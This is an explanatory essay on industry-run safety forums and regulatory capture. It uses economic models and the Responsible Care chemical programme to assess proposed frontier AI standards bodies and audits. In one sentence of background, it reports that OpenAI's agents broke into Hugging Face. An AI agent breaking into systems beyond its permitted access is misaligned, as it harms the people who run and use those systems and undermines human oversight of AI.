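# When industry-convened safety forums strengthen or capture AI regulation

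## What is an industry-convened safety forum?

An industry-convened safety forum is a standing body or regular meeting that firms set up to write safety rules for their own sector. Regulators often attend. Some forums do little more than publish a code of good practice. Others collect reports of accidents and near misses and circulate the lessons, meet the officials who are drafting a law, or certify their members, which means an auditor formally states that a firm, site or product meets the standard. Chemical makers, oil companies, paper mills and stockbrokers have all set up something similar, though such forums are rarer than one might guess. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, a chapter from the early 2000s, Nash found environmental management codes at only about seven of the thousands of US trade associations.

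The leading AI companies have had a joint forum since 2023, and in 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a more ambitious one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They had recently come under pressure after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, two researchers quit leading labs with public warnings, and Congress could not agree on a law. The three companies wanted federal oversight for the new body but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

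### Who does the convening

The founders of a forum usually decide who gets a vote, and well-known forums differ considerably in how they are set up. Firms acting alone launched Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, in 1989. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI likewise founded the Frontier Model Forum on their own in 2023. Firms and campaign groups together run the Forest Stewardship Council, whose label marks timber from forests that meet its rules. Standing standards committees, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, exist before a particular concern arises and take up topics as their members propose them.

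Governments convene firms too. In September 2026 six AI developers signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. President Trump called the pact "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A few agreements don't fit these categories. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted ten principles for AI after King Charles III invited interested parties to Dumfries House in Scotland. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had signed them by early December 2026, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

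Few of the historical cases were initiated by firms alone, so they are imperfect comparisons for what the AI companies propose. Campaign groups hold votes in the Forest Stewardship Council. FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers that the AI labs have taken as their model, works under a federal agency with authority over its rules. Chemical distributors wrote their code because the manufacturers that supplied them pressed them to. These outsiders probably raised standards. If so, a forum that firms run by themselves would do somewhat worse than these cases suggest.

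### From private code to legal duty

A rule is binding when a firm cannot drop it at will, because a law, licence or contract requires it or because the firm would lose a market without it. Verification is independent when the firm does not choose, pay or control the checker. Most forums start with neither binding rules nor independent verification, and it takes four steps to get to both.

| Step | What holds the firm to the rule | Who checks | Example |
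|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Private code | Its own promise | The firm | American textile makers' environmental code |
| 2. Code with audits | Membership or contract | An outside auditor | American chemical distributors' code |
| 3. Code recognised by government | A legal advantage for firms that follow it | Sometimes an outside body, sometimes the firm | European toy-safety standard |
| 4. Legal duty with independent inspection | Law, with penalties | Public inspectors, or others the firm does not choose | Federal inspection of American mines |

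The American Textile Manufacturers Institute launched its code, Encouraging Environmental Excellence, in 1992. Joining was voluntary, and about two-thirds of members did not sign up. On dealings with trading partners, those that did only had to describe how they had "worked with suppliers and customers to address environmental concerns", and nobody inspected them. The steps measure how a code is enforced, and a weakly enforced code can still have ambitious aims. All the American codes that Nash listed, including the textile one, called for "product stewardship", under which a firm takes responsibility for its product beyond the factory. That is close to the most demanding aim a code can have, but it is easy to adopt when nobody checks compliance.

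The National Association of Chemical Distributors went further, voting in 1998 to require every member to admit auditors from an outside contractor. It later expelled nine companies that refused. By April 2000 the contractor had carried out more than 120 audits and had told three companies to correct their systems and pay for a second visit. The audits were fairly shallow. Auditors confirmed that a distributor had a management system, such as a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals, but did not judge how well staff unloaded the trucks. The distributor owned the audit report, and the public seldom saw it. Nash had no evidence yet on whether the audits made distributors cleaner or safer.

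Government recognition changes what a firm gains from following a code. In the European Union, toys that meet the official safety standards are legally presumed to comply with the law, though manufacturers can prove compliance in other ways. If the standards cover every hazard of a toy, the manufacturer may assess its compliance itself; otherwise it must use an outside testing body. Recognition can therefore reduce outside checking, even though legal force and independent verification usually increase together along the scale.

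Congress, not a forum of mine owners, requires federal inspectors to make unannounced visits to every underground mine in the United States at least four times a year. Enforcement of such a law can still vary. Moss and Carpenter's *Conclusion* to a 2014 book on industry influence over regulators describes research by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer in which political leadership and public attention to mine safety together shaped how the agency enforced its rules.

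AI sits mostly at the bottom of this scale, with some exceptions. Under the White House accord, each of the six companies has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Because each company hires its own auditor, the accord would fall short of independent verification even if all six kept their pledges.

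California has the reverse arrangement. Its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, but does not require them to admit outside auditors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) points out that how California implements the act will matter for AI governance elsewhere.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would reach the top step. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with two rival bills, also not law, that would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

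### What regulatory capture means

The standard worry about industry forums is regulatory capture, a term that people use loosely. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define it as the process, or the result, of an industry repeatedly and deliberately steering its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Regulation here covers both the text of a law and the way officials apply it.

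The definition is demanding because it requires deliberate action. Anyone who alleges capture has to offer a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Very few allegations meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the American case that comes closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the now-defunct agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market, but even there they find proof of industry action elusive. They accept that the standard may miss some real capture, but think it is far more common for people to see capture where there is none.

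Capture also comes in degrees. Let B be the social benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that makes a regulation worth having. Moss and Carpenter call capture strong when B − K − C < η, and weak otherwise. Suppose the benefits are 100, the costs are 40 and η is zero. If capture causes a loss of 30, it is weak, because the regulation still leaves the public 30 better off than having none. If the loss is 70, capture is strong, because the net benefit falls to −10 and the public would do better with no regulation or an entirely new one.

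That calculation compares the regulation with a world without it, which favors a forum's defenders because almost any voluntary code is better than nothing. A harder and more relevant comparison is with the law that legislators might have passed if the code had not existed, since a code can be better than nothing and still worse than that law. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket, an online magazine about competition and regulation, that one way to define the public interest is by the statutes Congress has passed, so that capture means policy that serves industry over statutory intent. That definition works for an agency with a statute to carry out. Congress has passed no such statute for frontier AI, so a critic has to argue from bills and counterfactuals.

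Capture can affect the content of rules, their timing, or the market they govern.

Capture of content means weak rules, or decent rules that officials barely enforce. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and think it is probably now much more common than the older kind, in which firms seek rules that keep competitors out. One case they suspect dates from the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks and savings institutions they supervised.

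Capture of timing means that rules arrive late or never. The 2014 book has no separate name for it, but one remedy in the book is to have the White House office that reviews new regulations also examine agencies' inaction. This form is the hardest to prove, because the evidence is that a law did not pass when it might have. It may also do the most harm where technology moves quickly. Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is that most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after the bill became law.

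Capture of the market means rules that favour established firms. American limits on cotton dust in textile mills are a textbook example. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped pushing for changes once they had complied, and inferred that the capital cost of compliance was keeping newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the general difficulty of changing American law, or public support would also explain why the firms stopped.

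In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By Carpenter and Moss's tests, the charge is premature because the planned body has yet to issue a rule. It is still worth taking seriously, since a strict testing standard that only a few rich companies could afford might be very good for safety and very bad for competition. Finding or ruling out one form of capture therefore tells us little about the others.

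### Why motive does not settle the outcome

Most forums are founded partly out of self-interest, and critics often treat this as settling the argument. Their favourite example is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator. He wrote that the Commission's supervision was almost entirely nominal, that it satisfied the public's demand for control, and that the Commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss answer that it records an interested observer's prediction and is not direct evidence of what the Commission later did.

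Evidence that incumbents gained from a decision is not enough to show capture either. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which protected existing stations. Later writers attributed the decision to those stations' quiet influence, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence of that. Every major interest group, including listeners, had backed the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

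Moss and Carpenter summarise a more general reason for caution from the political scientist Nolan McCarty. Where a subject is complex, regulators need information that only the industry has, so policy can look friendly to firms even when officials are pursuing the public interest. The result may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. Frontier AI seems to be such a subject, so a regulator's presence at an industry meeting is weak evidence for or against capture.

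Two of Nash's trade associations offer a more direct test. Textile makers and chemical distributors both wanted to please the companies they traded with, but their associations ended up on different steps. The textile firms that joined their association's code tended to sell to clothing brands such as Levi's and The Gap, which had their own codes of conduct. The distributors depended on chemical manufacturers, whose contracts let them audit a distributor's premises at will. The distributors grew tired of a different audit from every supplier and pressed for a single compulsory one.

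Self-interest therefore led to considerably stronger enforcement among the distributors than in any other American trade association, but to a code that most members ignored among the textile makers. The two probably differed because the distributors' trading partners inspected them and were willing to stop doing business with them. All 16 mid-sized chemical companies that researchers interviewed in 1995 had begun auditing the carriers that moved their products, and a handful had already stopped using distributors that fell short.

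## Why do firms invite regulators in?

The chemical distributors accepted audits because their suppliers could stop doing business with them. Most firms that open talks with a regulator face no such pressure from suppliers. Economists usually explain their behaviour by the regulatory threat, which is the chance, as firms see it, that government will impose its own rules if they do too little. Voluntary measures cost money, so a firm acting on this motive must expect a law to cost it more. The formal models are mostly about cutting pollution, or "abatement", but the same algebra applies to any safety measure that costs firms money and benefits other people.

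### Making a campaign not worth the cost

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out a leading model of how firms forestall regulation in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Citizens who want a law must first learn about the problem, organise and lobby. Before they do, firms can voluntarily cut just enough pollution that the remaining benefit of a law no longer justifies the effort of a campaign.

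Suppose a law would cut pollution by 10 units, each unit cut is worth 10 to the public, and a campaign that is sure to win the law costs 40. If firms do nothing, citizens spend 40 to gain 100, and the law passes. If firms voluntarily cut 6 units, a law would add only 4 more, worth 40, which is no more than the campaign costs, so citizens have no reason to run it. The firms avoid cutting the last 4 units, which are usually the most expensive. Because the public ends up 60 better off either way, the firms keep the whole benefit of avoiding the political fight.

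The result depends on an organised public. If the campaign cost 90, firms could prevent the law by abating one unit, and if it cost more than 100, they would not need to abate at all. The public may therefore be quiet because campaigning is too expensive, so its silence is poor evidence that voluntary measures are adequate.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on toxic emissions in American states, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Firms cut their emissions more where the threat was greater. But state totals don't show which firms acted, and states with many conservationists may also have stricter officials.

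*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) studied 319 manufacturers that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had invited into its 33/50 programme. The programme asked firms to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, with no penalty for failing. The EPA eventually invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined. Firms were more likely to join if they were in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, which fits the forestalling model. Innes and Sam found no sign that firms joined to win over green consumers.

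One study found that regulators went easier on firms that joined the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme, and that the prospect of this treatment helped to draw firms in, although the agency had told them that joining would be "enforcement neutral". Participants cut their releases of the targeted chemicals by 59.3% between 1990 and 1996, against 42.9% for firms that stayed out. Some of the gap probably reflects firms that were planning cuts anyway, and other researchers have argued that the programme's effect vanishes after allowing for the general trend. Lighter inspection in exchange for less pollution may be a good arrangement for the public, since it frees inspectors to visit worse firms. But a firm that had captured its regulator would also want lighter inspection, so an outsider who saw only the fall in inspections could not tell whether the regulator was serving the public or had been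 captured.

### Bargaining under a threat of law

In the forestalling model, the firms act alone. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, instead model a negotiation between a regulator and a firm, both of whom know that a law might follow if the talks fail. They show that with a single firm, a deal that suits both sides always exists, but the amount of abatement in it depends on how likely the law is.

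A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows why. A law would require 10 units of abatement. Abating *a* units under the law costs firms *a*², so the law would cost them 100. Voluntary abatement costs only 0.8*a*² because firms can choose their own methods. Without a deal, the law passes with probability *p*.

The firms' expected cost without a deal is 100*p*, so they accept any voluntary level whose cost is no higher:

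0.8*a*² ≤ 100*p*, which means *a* ≤ √(125*p*).

A regulator who counts only abatement expects 10*p* units from holding out for the law, and accepts anything above that.

| Probability of the law (*p*) | Firms' expected cost without a deal | Least the regulator accepts | Most the firms accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 2.5 units | 5.6 units |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5 units | 7.9 units |
| 0.8 | 80 | 8 units | 10 units |

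The firms' 20% saving widens the range of possible deals, but a deal would exist without it. If voluntary abatement cost *a*², as mandated abatement does, the firms would accept up to 5 units at *p* = 0.25, still twice the regulator's minimum. Each extra unit costs more than the one before, so a certain, moderate cut costs firms less than a gamble on a large one. The regulator also avoids the effort of pushing a bill through. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) observe in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* that even a tiny inefficiency in the legislature is enough to produce a deal in their version of the model. We can therefore infer almost nothing about an agreement's quality from the fact that it exists.

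The deal's place in the range depends on who bargains better. At *p* = 0.25, even the best possible deal achieves little more than half of what the law would have required. The regulator could still truthfully report that it did better than the expected outcome without a deal, because the law was so unlikely to pass.

The model depends on a credible threat of regulation. If *p* falls to zero, the range disappears: firms may still attend meetings and sign statements, but they will not agree to anything that costs them money. Segerson and Miceli found that a high enough *p* makes the socially best level of abatement possible but does not guarantee it. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018), a review of the later literature, lists several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best with a strong threat behind them.

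### When the deal weakens the threat

Segerson and Miceli treated *p*, the probability of legislation, as fixed, which is convenient but probably wrong for most legislatures. A signed agreement gives legislators a reason to move on to other issues, and reviving an abandoned bill takes time.

If firms in the illustration sign up to 9 units at *p* = 0.8, keeping the promise costs them 0.8 × 81 = 64.8, less than the 80 they expected to lose without a deal. Congress then drops the bill, and the probability of a law falls to 0.25. If the firms break their promise, their expected cost is now only 25. That cost also arrives later, so a firm that values next year's money at 80 cents on the dollar will treat it as 20. The firm will therefore honour at most 5 units, since 0.8 × 25 = 20. The regulator gets at most 5 units after giving up a bill that would have delivered 8 in expectation.

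The compliance test in that example comes from Glachant's *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (2004). He pointed out that voluntary agreements, except in a few cases in the Netherlands and Belgium, were not legally binding, so a regulator could punish a firm that broke its agreement only by going back to the legislature. A firm that discounts the future heavily may sign just to postpone the law, with no intention of complying.

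Glachant's model only partly supports the argument, sometimes made, that voluntary deals are sensible when lobbyists have too much influence over Congress. Lobbying weakens the law, which makes a voluntary deal look better by comparison, but it also weakens the punishment for breaking the deal. In the model, voluntary agreements did better than legislation when Congress resisted lobbying and firms were patient. They also did better when Congress was easily swayed and firms were impatient, but only compared with a badly weakened law.

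Firms can also lower the threat of a law before negotiations begin. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm first abates unilaterally, and the regulator then decides how hard to push for a law. The more the firm has already done, the less a law would add, so the regulator pushes less. In the illustration, suppose 5 units of early abatement cut *p* from 0.8 to 0.4. If talks fail, the firm now has a 40% chance of paying 100 and a 60% chance of staying at 5 units, which cost 20. Its expected cost is 52, so the most abatement it will accept in a deal drops from 10 units to about 8. A firm that expects the regulator to bargain hard gains by abating early.

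Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that self-regulation harms the public when a negotiated deal follows it and helps when the regulator's only option is a law. With only a law available, the regulator can push as hard as before and eases off only when what remains is not worth the effort. These results disappear if the regulator influences the law's strictness instead of its probability. Lyon and Maxwell had earlier reached the opposite conclusion with a model in which the legislature moves before the negotiation and the regulator pays firms a subsidy. Still, an industry's early promises deserve a little suspicion when negotiations are about to start.

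Timing matters as well as stringency. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the Review of Economic Studies, models regulators, self-regulating firms and boycotts over time, and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Some delay may be worth the savings for pollution that accumulates slowly, but it does more harm where the technology changes every few months.

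### A self-regulator that government might overrule

Once a forum polices its members, it must decide how strictly to do so. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) studies this choice in bodies like the National Association of Securities Dealers, the predecessor of FINRA. *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) explains the mechanism clearly.

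A client hires an agent to make an investment. Only the agent sees the result, so he can report a poor outcome and keep the difference. The client can deter him with the threat of a fine, if somebody investigates often enough. The client can also offer a success fee large enough that the agent earns more by being honest. Investigation is cheaper for clients, but the agents' self-regulatory organisation aims to maximise its members' income, so it investigates rarely and clients have to offer bigger fees. The agents gain market power even though they compete for every client, because they jointly control how often anyone investigates.

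The government can also investigate, at a higher cost than the self-regulator, and it sees how strict the self-regulator is before deciding. Van Koten and Ortmann turned the model into payoffs for a laboratory game. The self-regulator chooses to investigate 0%, 32% or 67% of reports of poor outcomes, and the government then picks its best reply.

| Self-regulator investigates | Its payoff if government stays out | Government's best reply | Its payoff after that reply | Clients' payoff after that reply |
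|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | Investigate 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 17 | Investigate a further 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 11 | Stay out | 11 | 13 |

In the model, a self-regulator left alone would investigate 32% of reports and earn a payoff of 17. With the government watching, that choice brings in official investigators, whose higher costs drive clients away and reduce the payoff to 10. The self-regulator therefore investigates 67%, just enough to keep the government out, which earns it 11 and leaves clients better off than any other choice would. Laboratory subjects playing the self-regulator and the government behaved broadly as the model predicts.

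The margin between 11 and 10 is small. In another payoff table, the self-regulator's own investigations cost twice as much, with everything else unchanged. It then earns 10 by being strict and 11 by being lax while the government fills the gap, so it stays lax. A threat that works on one industry can therefore fail on another because checking is more expensive there. This may well be true of testing AI models for dangerous behaviour.

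The more important assumption is that the government can observe how strictly the self-regulator investigates. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (Van Koten, 2018) drops this assumption. In its model, the self-regulator announces a standard at the start, and the government learns only afterwards whether the self-regulator kept to it. The good outcome then disappears. The self-regulator has a strong incentive to announce strict checks and not carry them out, and the government foresees this. In equilibrium, the self-regulator does no checking and leaves the whole job to the more expensive government investigators. Laboratory tests supported this prediction. A fairly modest remedy is to have somebody verify that the self-regulator does what it announced and punish it if it doesn't.

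Without outside audits under SB 53, California can read what developers promise but cannot easily check whether they do it, somewhat like the government van Koten describes.

### Free riding

So far we have treated the industry as one firm, but in real industries some firms would let others pay to prevent regulation, which economists call free riding. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical firms, each emitting 10 units and earning $100. A regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16 and threatens to tax both firms $4 per unit emitted if they miss the target. Cutting emissions by *x* units costs a firm *x*² dollars. The table gives firm A's profit first and firm B's second.

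| | B takes part | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes part** | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| **A stays out** | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If B joins, A earns 100 by staying out and 96 by joining, so A stays out. If B stays out, A earns 84 by making the whole cut itself and 64 by letting the tax take effect, so A makes the cut. One firm therefore makes the whole cut of 4 units. This meets the industry's target but costs 16, whereas two cuts of 2 units would have cost 8 in total.

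Tougher targets make the arrangement fragile. If the regulator wants 12 units instead of 16, a firm that cuts alone earns 36, the same as under the tax, so neither firm has a reason to go first and the voluntary scheme may fail. Dawson and Segerson show that with many firms, a subgroup will generally take part and the rest will free-ride. The threat still works in their model because it falls on every firm if the industry misses the target, and because each participant knows that its own withdrawal would make the agreement fail. Neither condition is likely to hold in a large industry with a vague target. A scheme with little policing may also suffer from adverse selection, attracting the firms with most to hide.

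Frontier AI has few developers, which should make coordination easier, but each can badly damage the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry through public backlash, while the savings from cutting corners would go to that developer alone. Self-interested firms are therefore likely to take too little care. The paper proposes compulsory insurance, with the insurer acting as the industry's central self-regulator. The mandate would force every developer to take part, and government approval would shield cooperation on safety from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

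Careful firms have a legitimate reason to want regulators involved, because a voluntary body can't stop careless firms from free riding. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) makes a related point with a model of a general-purpose AI developer and the specialist firms that adapt its product. In the model, a suitable safety standard that binds both can leave both better off than no regulation, because each can rely on the other's effort. Weak rules that bind only the specialists can backfire. An AI developer that lobbies for binding rules may therefore be sincere, and a useful check is whether those rules would bind the developer itself.

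### Raising rivals' costs

A firm may also want a rule because the rule hurts its competitors more than it hurts the firm. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, gave the first formal model of this strategy and contrasted it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, summarise why raising rivals' costs is more believable than predatory pricing: it can bring gains straight away, and it works even if the rival stays in business.

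Earlier theory mostly dealt with costs that rise with output, but safety rules often impose fixed costs. If a testing standard costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 50% for one with $40 million. The smaller company would probably have to leave the market, sell itself or find a richer partner.

The large company still has to recover its own $20 million. If it keeps 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs $100 million in extra sales. Driving out one rival with $40 million in revenue would bring in at most $8 million of profit. The strategy is profitable only if the rule removes several small rivals, stops a newcomer before it grows, or lets the large company raise its prices.

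*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large technology firms have strong incentives to frame problems so that the solutions are rules they are best placed to satisfy. This incentive doesn't prove that firms act on it, but it predicts different behaviour from forestalling. A firm that wants to forestall a law will invite regulators in and hope the bill fails, while one that wants to burden its rivals will support the bill and resist exemptions for small companies. The incumbent's advantage depends mostly on the testing fee being fixed. If regulators set the fee at 0.2% of revenue instead, the company earning $40 million would pay $80,000, and most of that advantage would disappear.

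## Did Responsible Care make chemical plants cleaner and safer?

Responsible Care is probably the best case for testing whether firms in a voluntary programme do just enough to forestall a law, and whether weak policing leads to adverse selection. American chemical plants have had to report their toxic releases to the EPA every year since 1987, whether or not their owners belong to the programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members plant by plant, which is possible in few other industries.

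### From a one-page statement to six codes

Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace the programme to a one-page statement of good intentions that the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote in 1979. The association's members shared an image problem. When Dow Canada surveyed opinion around its plants in the early 1980s, people living within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, but people further away judged Dow by the reputation of the whole industry, so running clean plants did little for Dow's name unless its competitors did the same.

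A dozen members signed the statement in 1983. Several others hesitated, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might treat it as the standard of care after an accident. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Estimates of the deaths range from 3,000 to 20,000. The Canadian association made the statement a condition of membership that year, and its committees later wrote six codes with 152 requirements, covering areas from research to hazardous waste. A panel of 12 outside experts and environmental and labour advocates reviewed the drafts. The association also hoped to prevent stricter rules, since the federal government was reviewing its controls on toxic substances.

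The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, adopted a version of Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. The association too had reason to worry about public opinion, because the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution prevention, process safety, distribution, workers' health and product stewardship.

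These codes specified what firms had to organise but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent, redesigning its production line or using less paper in its offices.

Enforcement was lenient. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association could revoke a company's membership, but had never done so over the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this leniency, because it often limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. In 1996 the association added a voluntary peer review of members' management systems,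 which did not cover emissions or breaches of the law (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Compulsory outside audits began only in 2005.

Canada moved sooner, and from 1994 a team of industry experts, a member of the outside panel and a local resident checked each company against the codes. The association once asked a member to leave for neglecting public outreach. But membership did not guarantee good behaviour. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member, received the largest penalty ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental legislation.

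The Canadian association reported that its members cut their emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while output grew. Moffet and colleagues attribute the fall to several causes, including compulsory reporting, a separate voluntary programme and legal limits on some chemicals, but the officials and campaigners they interviewed agreed that Responsible Care had spread the cuts beyond a few leading firms. That view is hard to test statistically because members owned more than 90% of Canada's chemical manufacturing capacity, leaving few non-members for comparison. The statistical studies all examine the American programme, which had weaker checks and whose members owned only about a third of the country's plants.

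### Pollution

King and Lenox followed 3,606 American plants from 1987 to 1996. Because the federal list of chemicals included both phosgene, which armies have used as a poison gas, and food colouring, they gave more weight to chemicals that trigger an emergency response under federal law at smaller spill sizes. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then compared each plant's releases with what its size and line of business would predict.

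Companies whose plants were dirty for their line of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as adverse selection predicts. Large companies and those with well-known names were also more likely to belong, and they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

That last result is statistically significant when King and Lenox compare members with non-members directly, but not when they compare each company or plant with its own past. The second method removes permanent differences between firms, but it relies entirely on the few that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not speed up members' progress. King and Lenox are cautious about saying that it slowed members down.

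The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same decade. A trade association could truthfully advertise that figure even if its programme had done nothing. The decline sped up after 1990 because non-members began cutting faster, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned campaigners' attention towards the companies outside it. Another possibility is that members counted their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

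The harder problem is that companies chose whether to join. If the companies whose pollution was hardest to cut joined because they needed good publicity, they would have improved slowly with or without the programme, but a simple comparison with non-members would make the programme look responsible. If the companies most committed to the environment joined instead, the comparison would make the programme look more effective than it was.

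Gamper-Rabindran and Finger address this with instrumental variables in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* An instrument is something that changes the chance that a plant's owner will join but does not otherwise affect that plant's pollution. Their method relies on the fact that companies join as a whole, while pollution happens plant by plant. If local officials press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, Dow must spend that money anyway, so joining Responsible Care costs it less. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, but the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no other reason to clean up the Louisiana plant.

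The method first predicts the Louisiana plant's membership from the circumstances of Dow's other plants, such as how strictly the law already limits their emissions and the kind of neighbourhoods they are in. It then relates the plant's pollution to that predicted membership, leaving aside any private reasons Dow had for joining. About a quarter of the plants belonged to companies with only one plant, so the method could not be used for them. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger relied on other predictors, including whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

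A study published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. Membership also raised pollution relative to a plant's size by 15.1%.

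An earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants, gives some reason to doubt the exact size of the effect. Its main estimates put pollution per employee only a few per cent higher at member plants, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The results in both versions indicate that the programme did not produce a worthwhile cut in pollution, but the claim that it made plants dirtier depends more on the sample and the method.

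The instruments also have weak points. If Dow's engineers develop a cleaner process in New Jersey and pass it on to Louisiana, events at one plant do affect pollution at the other. The standard statistical tests showed no sign of this, but passing them doesn't prove that an instrument is good. The draft also uses a company's membership in the previous year as a predictor, which is more questionable because whatever led the company to join may still be influencing its pollution.

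Dawson and Segerson's model of free riding suggests that an average could hide a group of conscientious members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for such a group in the draft. Plant or firm size made little difference. Dirtier plants did somewhat better under the programme than cleaner ones, perhaps because they had more to learn. But the programme significantly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1% of participating plants.

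### Accidents

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on safety. They combined the pollution records with federal records of workplace accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and found 304 such accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members had a higher raw accident rate, with 1.59 accidents a year for every 100 plants against 1.12 for non-members. But members also tended to own larger and more polluting plants, so this comparison is weak evidence of the programme's effect.

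Their instrument was the share of a company's toxic releases that federal law classed as hazardous air pollutants. Companies had to install strict controls on these pollutants anyway, so those that released a lot of them could accept Responsible Care's pollution code at little extra cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the controls, which burn or absorb gases before they leave the plant, do nothing to prevent falls or explosions. This is reasonable, though a company that rebuilds part of a plant to control its fumes may also make the plant safer.

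The model estimates how many accidents members' plants would have had if their owners had not joined Responsible Care. The figures are annual accidents per 100 member plants.

| Type of accident | Without the programme | With the programme | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Process-safety accidents, or accidents involving breaches of rules that the codes also cover | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
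| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

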